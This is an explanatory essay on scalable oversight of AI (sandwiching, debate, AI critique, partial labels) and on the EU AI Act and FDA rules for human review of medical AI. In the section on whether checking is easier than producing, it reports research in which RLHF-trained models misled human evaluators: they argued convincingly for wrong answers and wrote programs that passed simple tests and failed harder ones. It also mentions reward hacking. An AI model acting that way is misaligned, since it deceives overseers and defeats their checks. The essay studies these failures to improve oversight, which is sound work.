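In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the steps:

1. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts.
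2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, for example by questioning or retraining it. They get no help from the experts, not even written material.
3. The non-experts stop when they are convinced that the model is reliable.
4. Experts judge the result and compare it with what they could have got from the model themselves.

If the experts find failures, the researchers change the method and try again. They hope to develop a method that works the first time, which people could then use on systems no expert can check.

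Cotra's example was medical advice. GPT-3, a leading model at the time, had learned from far more medical research than any clinician could read, but also from outdated studies and uninformed posts. The challenge was for people without medical training to make it give only appropriate advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. The Kano trial had a similar structure, except that the health workers could not improve the model.

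A non-expert supervising a stronger model is in much the same position as a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but not the law, and the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. Even after centuries of practice, an owner who is also a lawyer will probably get a better contract. However, an overseer can do things to a model that a client can't do to a lawyer, such as erase its memory of the conversation and ask the same question again.

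### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version in which participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. All questions had four possible answers. One group answered exam questions, some at professional level. The other answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

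| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best automatic method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, but only four people in each group contributed to these figures. The researchers left out a fifth person who had scored far higher than the others without help (84% on exam questions and 89% on stories). They also revealed the right answer after each question, which a real overseer would not usually learn. When the combined vote on an exam question had the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was wrong 19% of the time.

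The participants thought they had learned to cross-examine the model. They asked it about each possible answer separately, cleared the conversation in between and looked for contradictions. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias*, they found that people were less likely to answer exam questions correctly when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. The participants may have done well mainly by answering the questions they could and copying the model's answers to the rest.

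A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the exam questions and guesses among four options on the others:

57.2% = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4, so *k* = 43%.

If that person copies the model's direct answer instead of guessing,

accuracy = 43% + 57% × 57.2% = 76%.

The real figure was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that people can tell which questions they can answer and that the model does equally well on the others. Still, people could have achieved the exam result without catching a single error by the model. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, compared with a real figure of 76.8%, so more of that result could have come from checking the model's answers. Participants could ask the model for a quotation and look for it in the text.

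Copying the model when in doubt works less well as models improve, because the person has nothing to add once the model can also supply the 43% that the person knows.

### Help that made people worse

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

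In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to an OpenAI chatbot and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. The model's direct answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, and 72 of the 192 people got that question right. In 20 of those cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation, so the person only had to accept it. In 40, the person had noticed contradictions in the model's replies, put together the right answer from several replies, or both.

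Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not clearly improve their overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% for the others), but they were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the result needs confirmation.

The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they gave a first answer, read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes without AI. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them test its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means.

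| Participants | With research questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% |
| All | 73% | 74% |

The lists made no clear difference overall, but in the first wave people who had them did significantly worse, by about one question in 48. Experts judged that only about 40% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so people may have wasted time on the rest. In the second wave, the researchers paid $15 for each right answer and gave people more freedom over how long to search, which may have removed the harm. The second wave was also small, and the researchers had not planned the comparison by wave either.

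The lists also seem to have reduced trust in the AI only when it was right. People who had them moved less towards its correct answers, but no less towards its wrong ones.

In both groups, web research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may feel they have confirmed the conclusion. Alternatively, the questions that fooled the AI may also be ones on which a web search would mislead anybody.

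Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people in the main experiment, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in that experiment. Ten people are too few to prove that the AI's answers held good researchers back, but the AI added little to what people could find out alone.

### Debate

The arguments for both answers in the first experiment were a very short version of debate, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and the overseer acts as judge. The opposing model can find and explain a mistake that a judge who doesn't know the subject would miss. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

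Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helped 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half the participants held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions they questioned two AI debaters over three rounds, and in others a single AI adviser who argued for an answer chosen at random. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with the single adviser it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

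The single adviser often persuaded people even when it was wrong. According to the paper's counts, people ended up agreeing with the adviser in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. Of the people who started with the right answer and heard the adviser argue against it, only 49% still had it at the end. Debate particularly protected people with mainstream views, who gave up a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

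Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a newer experiment with stronger debaters, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and people read a debate of three short turns per side. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of people who talked to a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

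This result is encouraging but weaker than the title suggests. The study had 507 participants, but judging from the percentages, only 92 were in the main debate group and 80 had the single adviser. The debate group initially scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so a debate that merely left them unsure would also have raised their score. The gap of about 9 points between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. The researchers also wrote the claims and did not have experts in each field verify them.

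Combining several judges helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers weighted each person's vote by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Among people who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61.3% of everyone. A clinic could use low confidence as a reason for referral, although in the skin study an LLM's reasons for a wrong diagnosis made confidence a less reliable guide.

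Both studies compare debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time. This understates how well people would do with advice from a real AI system, which gives the answer it favours and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using debate or a similar method did better than people who just read a modern model's preferred answer. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, got 85% of the claims right before it read any debate. So anyone who wanted the right answer would have done better to ask that model than to judge a debate. Debate is still worth studying, because an overseer who always defers to a model can't notice when it is wrong.

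### Critique

An AI can also help by criticising an answer instead of arguing for its opposite. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Their own experiment, at Google DeepMind, shows which parts of such help are useful. Participants checked whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's model, were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while people alone were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers tested different kinds of help on these 280 sentences.

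The only help that improved overall accuracy was showing people the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted, but not its conclusions. They were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% without help. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right (86%) but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. Two opposing AI reports, similar to a one-round debate, made little difference, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored them.

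The benefit didn't last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, their accuracy without help on the full set had risen to 82.7%. The quoted passages no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full report with its verdict and confidence score now made people less accurate. A clinic that tests an aid on new staff should therefore test it again once they have experience.

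### Models as stand-ins for people

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weaker model as the overseer instead. Carro and colleagues tested human and model judges on the same topics.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

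These models are poor substitutes for the human participants because they already knew most of the answers. A debate could give people information they lacked, but it could do little to a well-informed model except persuade it to abandon a right answer. The researchers tried to make the models more like the people by instructing them to hold a false belief, but a model that ignored a good argument may then just have been following instructions.

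Using AI judges in place of people can also make oversight look easier than it is. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. After debate, the AI judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the people.

Using a model as the judge is easier to justify when the aim is to train another model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training in which one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and a third decides. The method reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. Training this way could give overseers a more honest system to check, but the result is not evidence that a non-expert could judge the same exchange.

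### Breaking a task into small choices

Another approach is to ask the overseer easier questions. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried this with software in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Someone who asks an AI for a recipe-sharing website may be unable to list everything the site needs or to tell from the finished code whether the AI understood the request.

Their system first divides the project into a tree of topics, such as main functions, business rules and design. It then goes through the branches one at a time and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also reply "don't know" or "don't care". After each topic, the system summarises the user's preferences and revises the remaining questions to fit them. Finally, it writes a requirements document, before anyone has written any code.

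The researchers scored each document by the share of the user's intended requirements that it met.

| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The 54% improvement reported in the abstract is Gemini's relative gain over ordinary conversation (55.4 ÷ 35.9 = 1.54), the largest in the table. Claude's gain over the coding tool was only about 2 percentage points. The overall scores also fit poorly with the scores for the five parts of each document. Averaging the parts equally would give Gemini a gain of 31%.

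A bigger limitation is that another model simulated the users in this comparison, and it had the full list of intended requirements. Real users often discover what they want along the way, and they get tired of answering questions.

Even if the method works for real people, it helps them give instructions more than it helps them check the AI's work. The user is the best authority on what the website is for, so small choices let them contribute something the AI can't know. A health worker could similarly choose between treatments based on which drugs are in stock or whether the patient can return tomorrow, but dividing a diagnosis into parts doesn't make a non-expert an authority on those parts.

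### Ruling out answers

Specialists can also be non-experts outside their own field. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such partial labels, even if nobody knows the full answer.

Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, each in a different specialist's field. For every case, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the correct diagnosis is in that specialist's field. About a quarter of the answers will be yes, which settles the case, and the rest will rule out one diagnosis.

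If the specialist said no in 100 cases and the AI chose the ruled-out diagnosis in 10 of them, those 10 answers are certainly wrong. Each case has three wrong diagnoses, and the specialist ruled out one of them at random, so this check catches only about a third of the AI's errors. The AI therefore made about 30 errors, and its accuracy is about 70%.

In general, with *K* possible answers, if the AI avoids the ruled-out answer in a share *q* of cases,

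estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2).

Here that is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Partial labels carry less information, so the estimate is less precise. With 100 of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, compared with 9 for 100 full answers. Yin and colleagues calculate how many partial labels would give the same precision as one full answer:

1 + (*K* − 2) ÷ accuracy = 1 + 2 ÷ 0.7 = 3.9.

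Ruling out an answer is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than about a quarter of the effort of finding the full answer, or if nobody can find the full answer.

The method depends on specialists being right about their own fields. Each time a specialist wrongly rules out a diagnosis the AI got right, the calculation adds three errors to the AI's total. The method also depends on choosing the specialist at random. A community health worker can often rule out malaria with a negative test, but if every partial label were "not malaria", the clinic would learn only how often the AI wrongly diagnosed malaria. The estimate describes the AI's overall performance and leaves two-thirds of the individual errors unidentified.

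### Is checking easier than producing?

Most of these methods assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one, which is plainly true of some tasks. Someone who can't write a program can still run it and see that it crashes, and someone who couldn't have found a passage in a long story can still compare a quotation with the text. In both cases, what the overseer learns doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI is.

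However, such a fact may cover only part of the answer. A program can pass three tests and fail the fourth, and a quotation can be genuine but irrelevant. Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one. Recchia and colleagues cite research in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with a subtly faulty program, even though they could write a correct one themselves.

Checking also gets harder when developers train a model to win approval. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the first model can raise its score by producing more of them.

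*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with two small models. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF training.

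Training the model made people approve more of its answers without making many more of them correct. On the reading questions, people approved 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards, although their own ability had not changed. The model had learned to select or invent favourable evidence and to build consistent arguments for wrong answers.

The programming result is more worrying, because the students could run the programs and write their own tests, yet they still approved 18.3 percentage points more of the wrong programs after the model's training. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically written two or three simple tests per program. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they imitated this habit by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed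 harder ones. Its programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

These were small models by current standards, and people with more time would probably have caught more errors. The programming reward was also cruder than real human ratings. But the models became more misleading through ordinary training on an imperfect measure of approval, without being instructed to deceive anyone.

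A clinic could create the same problem by tuning its AI on whether health workers accept the advice. Training would reduce errors that the workers can recognise, such as an impossible dose, but wouldn't penalise errors they can't. The acceptance rate would rise, and the remaining mistakes would be harder for the workers to catch. To avoid this, the clinic would have to train the model on information other than the workers' approval, such as expert diagnoses or patient outcomes.

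## What the law asks of the person who oversees

Laws on human oversight seldom specify how many mistakes an overseer must catch. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make oversight of their systems possible, and it requires the organisations that use those systems to assign suitable people to oversee them. US law, by contrast, may exempt a program from regulation as a medical device if a health professional can review the reasons for its advice.

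### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The Act calls the company that makes a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. According to *Article 14* on the European Commission's website, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

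- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

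Neither article sets a minimum for how well the overseer must perform. A provider has to help a nurse interpret a diagnosis correctly, but no rule sets the share of wrong diagnoses the nurse must catch. The duty on over-reliance is particularly weak because it requires only awareness. The people in Recchia and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI was sometimes wrong, and web research still made them more confident in its wrong answers.

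The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 has no such rule for medical diagnoses. Even if it did, two community health workers who lacked the same knowledge would often miss the same mistake.

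### When these duties apply

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
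| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

*Artificial intelligence*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives medical devices as an example of the second group. A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic system in July 2028 and use it for years without coming under Article 26, as long as the system's design didn't change significantly. The duties for medical devices could also shrink before then, because the July regulation lets the Commission limit requirements where other EU laws already give equal protection.

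The general duty on AI literacy already applies, but the same regulation weakened it. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### When nobody available meets the standard

Article 26 doesn't define "necessary competence". It could mean that overseers must know enough medicine to judge the output themselves. If so, a rural clinic without a doctor could not lawfully use a system that gives doctor-level advice, however accurate the advice was.

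It could also mean that overseers must be able to do the things listed in Article 14. A nurse could learn the limits of a system that answers one narrow question and when to reject its output. That would be much harder with a system that suggests diagnoses for any patient, because watching for faults arguably includes noticing when a diagnosis is wrong.

The second reading fits the text better. Article 14 allows oversight measures to vary with the risk and the setting, and Article 26 lists support separately from competence, so a doctor on the phone could presumably make up for some of what the nurse doesn't know. But a deployer can't call someone competent merely because they are available. If nobody on the staff can oversee the system effectively even with support, the deployer would have to limit it to outputs the staff can check, or not use it.

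Assigning oversight to someone less qualified than the user the provider had in mind can itself have legal consequences. If the provider's instructions require a physician to review every output, a clinic that gives the job to a nurse would probably breach Article 26, even if the nurse could check a particular output just as well.

The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying both articles, which may settle some of this. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial commentary, points out that explanations can assume knowledge the overseer lacks, and recommends testing them with the people who will oversee the system. The guidelines could usefully require such tests, provided the tests measure how often people accept wrong output. A test of clarity alone could favour the most persuasive system.

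### The US exemption

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, reissued its guidance on this exemption on 29 January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but it explains how the agency interprets the law. Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
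2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA advises makers to explain in plain language how they developed the software, what information it uses and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. The intended user has to be able to understand all this. One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure based on practice guidelines. The FDA expects the program's users to have enough time and training to understand those guidelines.

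Urgent decisions don't qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency would regulate the same program if it predicted a problem within the next 24 hours.

In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, agency official Aneesh Deoras said that software using an LLM may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its advice. The FDA can ask for evidence from usability tests when it has doubts, but it doesn't recommend any particular test.

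It can be hard to tell whether software counts as a device. The Kenyan tool, AI Consult, reads typed notes, so it could probably meet the first criterion. But one of its red alerts recommended oxygen for a very sick infant, and the FDA counts software as a device if it detects life-threatening conditions and raises an alarm.

The exemption assumes that a professional who can see the reasons for advice will rely mainly on their own judgement. That may be true of a drug-interaction warning that links to the drug's official label. It is less likely when an LLM writes the reasons, since such reasons made lay people in the skin study more likely to follow both good and bad advice. A professional who reviews the reasons may also miss a symptom that nobody recorded. Because the fourth criterion depends on the intended user, a program intended for kidney specialists can meet it and still be too hard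 for a nurse to check.

In the US, having a human reviewer can be part of the reason a system isn't regulated as a device. The EU instead treats the reviewer as an extra safeguard for a system it regulates anyway. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines keep a system in the high-risk category even when a person reviews its output.

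### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, before the patient notices anything wrong. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that screens for this damage without a specialist reading the photographs. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes and retake any pictures the software rejects for poor quality. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to screen again in 12 months.

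Such a system can't use the exemption for decision support, however well it explains its results, because the FDA treats all software that analyses medical images as a device. The maker therefore had to prove its accuracy. In the main trial, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, the system detected about 87% of the people with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the others. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training.

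The operator's job includes only tasks a non-specialist can do. Checking that a photograph is usable is much like checking the control line on a malaria test, and the referral rule means the operator doesn't have to make a diagnosis. But the operator cannot notice a missed case. At 87% sensitivity, about 13 of every 100 people with the disease would be told to come back in a year. Their safety depends on the system's measured accuracy and on the next screening.

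This arrangement makes more sense than asking the operator to approve a diagnosis from a picture they can't interpret. It works because the system answers one question about one disease, so a trial can measure how often it is right. An LLM that answers any medical question has no single accuracy figure, but its developer could still test one narrow function in the same way, such as deciding whether a child with a cough needs referral.

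### Criticism of the "clinician in the loop"

Many hospitals use AI on the condition that a clinician approves or rejects its output. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) argues that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who cannot reliably fulfil it. In his example, an endocrinologist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's rating could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Rejecting it means the endocrinologist has to document the decision, reassure the patient and risk liability if the lump turns out to be cancer.

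The endocrinologist has the authority to disagree, but disagreeing takes extra work and carries a personal risk. A nurse in the same position would face similar pressure but would have less knowledge to justify overriding the AI.

Other critics blame working conditions. *Who's really in the loop* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a *Lancet* article in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure and automation bias often reduce human review to a quick approval, which reassures people without protecting patients. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality calls the clinician the "final filter" for AI output and warns that people become less vigilant when a system rarely fails.

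These are strong arguments against making the clinician the only safeguard, but weaker ones against involving a clinician at all. A reviewer who catches some errors can still help if nobody relies on them to catch the rest.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for effective oversight proposed by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. The overseer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. The EU and US rules cover these conditions only partly.

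| Condition | EU AI Act | US exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The overseer must be able to understand the system and interpret its output | The intended user must be able to understand the basis of the advice |
| Time | Not named, though "support" could include it | Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify |
| Authority | The deployer must assign people who have it | Not a criterion |
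| Ability to intervene | The overseer must be able to override the output and stop the system | The software must not replace or direct the professional's judgement |

The most obvious omission from the EU rules is time for oversight, and a lack of time is probably one reason Kenyan clinical officers didn't use good advice. The US rule excludes urgent decisions, but it doesn't ensure that staff in a busy clinic have time for non-urgent ones.

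Meeting all four conditions may still not be enough, because a person can understand the system without knowing enough medicine to check its advice. A health worker can know that an LLM sometimes misses pneumonia, for example, and still be unable to tell which child has it. The Kano health workers were free to reject any advice, but they accepted good and bad advice at almost the same rate.

Abulibdeh and colleagues also propose moving legal liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use AI, which can do more about the problem. A hospital can hire staff or stop using a system, and a developer can improve the system's accuracy. The overseer could still be responsible for what they control, such as examining the patient and following the referral rule.

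### What a person on site can add

Someone who is with the patient may notice things the AI has no information about. Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, argue that a physician can take account of the patient's other illnesses and prevent unsafe care. Regulators who rely on incident reports usually learn of harm only afterwards, if at all. Morrell and colleagues cite an FDA estimate that only 0.5% of incidents with medical devices are reported.

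Some of this doesn't require a physician. A community health worker can see that a child has become drowsy since the AI gave its advice, or that the record belongs to another patient.

This is a good reason to keep a person on site and to let them stop the AI without having to prove that it is wrong. It doesn't justify holding that person responsible for mistakes they cannot detect. Stopping the AI can also be unsafe. A clinic that rejects the AI's advice to treat a sick child still has to care for the child, so it needs to decide in advance what to do instead, usually a referral or a call to a doctor.

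### Places without experts

A rule that an expert must review every output could keep AI out of places with the fewest experts. *Human in the loop requirement and AI healthcare applications in low-resource settings* surveys earlier research and finds such requirements impractical for clinics that use AI because they lack medical experts. It recommends basing regulation on the human right to science, which would give more weight to access while still requiring safety. Abulibdeh and colleagues agree that constant human availability is "structurally unrealistic" in many poorer countries, but they want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems.

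How much harm a strict rule does depends on whether the AI helps when no expert reviews its advice. Suppose a group of clinics sees 1,000 patients a month, and its only doctor has time to review the AI's advice for 100 of them. Suppose also, generously, that the doctor catches every serious error the AI would cause. The figures in the table are invented.

| Effect of unreviewed AI per 100 patients | AI only with expert review (100 patients) | AI for everyone, without review (1,000 patients) |
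|---|---|---|
| Prevents 4 serious errors, causes 1 | 4 fewer errors | 30 fewer errors |
| Prevents 1 serious error, causes 2 | 1 fewer error | 10 more errors |

The strict rule denies most patients a real benefit in the first case and protects them in the second. The argument from access therefore depends on evidence that the particular system helps in clinics like these. In Kano, the AI's advice led to little measurable improvement, so a strict rule would have denied those patients little. The eye-screening system has much better evidence, and requiring a specialist to read every photograph would defeat its purpose.

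The AI Act doesn't clearly impose such a strict rule, but a regulator would in effect create one by reading "necessary competence" as the ability to do the AI's job.

### Licensing AI like a nurse practitioner

Morrell and colleagues suggest regulating autonomous medical AI the way US states regulate nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe. Some states let them practise independently. Others require them to collaborate with a physician or work under a physician's supervision. In those states, a written agreement sets out what the nurse may do, which drugs they may prescribe and how the physician will oversee them.

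Under the proposal, the FDA would assign each AI product to one of three similar levels. Only the lowest-risk products could operate without a physician. The others would need a written protocol specifying how physicians will oversee the product and which of its functions are switched on. The physicians would have to work at the practice that uses the product, specialise in the same field and have training in overseeing it. If problems arose, a regulator could revoke the protocol and, if necessary, the physician's authority to oversee AI.

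A defined scope would also help less expert overseers. A clinic could switch on only the functions that its staff can check or that the maker has proved accurate, and leave the rest off until a doctor is available. Being able to revoke permission also matters, because a system that did well in a trial may do worse with other patients.

However, the proposal assumes that a physician will be available in most or all of the places that use these products. That may be realistic for a kiosk in an American pharmacy with doctors on call remotely, but it often isn't for a rural clinic in Nigeria. The proposal also covers only products that the FDA reviews, so an LLM that qualified for the decision-support exemption would not need a licence.

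The comparison with nurses has limits as well. Morrell and colleagues cite a review that found independent practice by nurse practitioners improved access to care without lowering quality, and they expect similar benefits from independent AI. But a nurse's education and clinical training are reasonable evidence of how the nurse will handle related cases, and a good nurse knows when to ask for help. An AI system can do well on one task and fail at a closely related one without signalling any uncertainty. If thousands of clinics use the same system, its faults affect all of them.

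Morrell and colleagues expect physician oversight to be particularly necessary when these products are new, which suggests that supervision could loosen as a product builds a good record. A nurse's years of practice count because the same person keeps the experience, but a developer can replace an AI model overnight. The record should therefore belong to a particular version of the model, and a major update should bring back closer supervision.

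The record also has to be long enough. If experts check a random sample of *n* cases and find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that

rate of serious errors < 3 ÷ *n*.

To show that a system makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 500 cases, experts would have to check about 1,500 cases and find no serious errors. A year of use without complaints would be much weaker evidence, because overseers who can't recognise a mistake won't complain about it.

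## Combining lay review, referral and expert audit

A clinic's overseer can refer doubtful outputs to an expert, and an expert can also check some of the outputs that the overseer accepted. How much each layer of review helps depends mainly on how many errors reach it.

### One thousand outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain a serious error. A lay reviewer (an overseer with little medical training) reads them all and refers any that look wrong to a doctor. Assume the reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 86%, about what frontline health workers achieved when screening infants for severe illness. Those figures don't come from AI oversight, and the Kano health workers did much worse with AI advice.

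errors referred = 50 × 0.80 = 40

sound outputs referred = 950 × 0.14 = 133

The doctor therefore gets 173 cases, and the reviewer accepts the other 827, including 10 errors. Now suppose the developer improves the AI so that it makes only 5 errors.

| | AI makes 50 errors | AI makes 5 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors referred | 40 | 4 |
| Sound outputs referred | 133 | 139 |
| All referrals | 173 | 143 |
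| Referrals per real error | 4 | 36 |
| Errors accepted | 10 | 1 |

The AI makes 90% fewer errors, but the doctor's workload falls by only 17%, because most referrals are false alarms about sound outputs, and there are about as many of those as before. To reduce the workload further, the clinic would need a more specific reviewer. At 95% specificity, the doctor would get about 54 cases instead of 143.

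The doctor's own mistakes also matter more as the AI improves. Suppose the doctor decides every referred case from scratch and is right 90% of the time. With the weaker AI, the doctor corrects 36 of the 40 errors but gets 13 cases wrong that the AI had right, so total errors fall from 50 to about 27. With the better AI, the doctor corrects nearly all of the 4 errors but gets 14 cases wrong that the AI had right, so total errors rise from 5 to about 15. Referral helps only if the doctor is more accurate than the AI on the referred cases, and the better AI is already right on 97% of them. A doctor who changed the AI's answer only for a clear reason would introduce fewer errors.

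### When errors become rare

The table's figures depend on the reviewer staying equally careful when only one output in 200 is wrong. That is unlikely, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear.

Easing off can even be rational. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who wants to save as much time as possible, including time lost later to missed errors. Checking pays only if the AI's error rate is above a threshold:

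threshold = minutes to find an error ÷ (minutes a missed error costs − minutes to fix one).

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600. The threshold is therefore an error rate of 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. The worker doesn't check at all if the AI's error rate is below this, and otherwise checks only until missed errors fall to 0.85% of outputs, however high the AI's error rate is.

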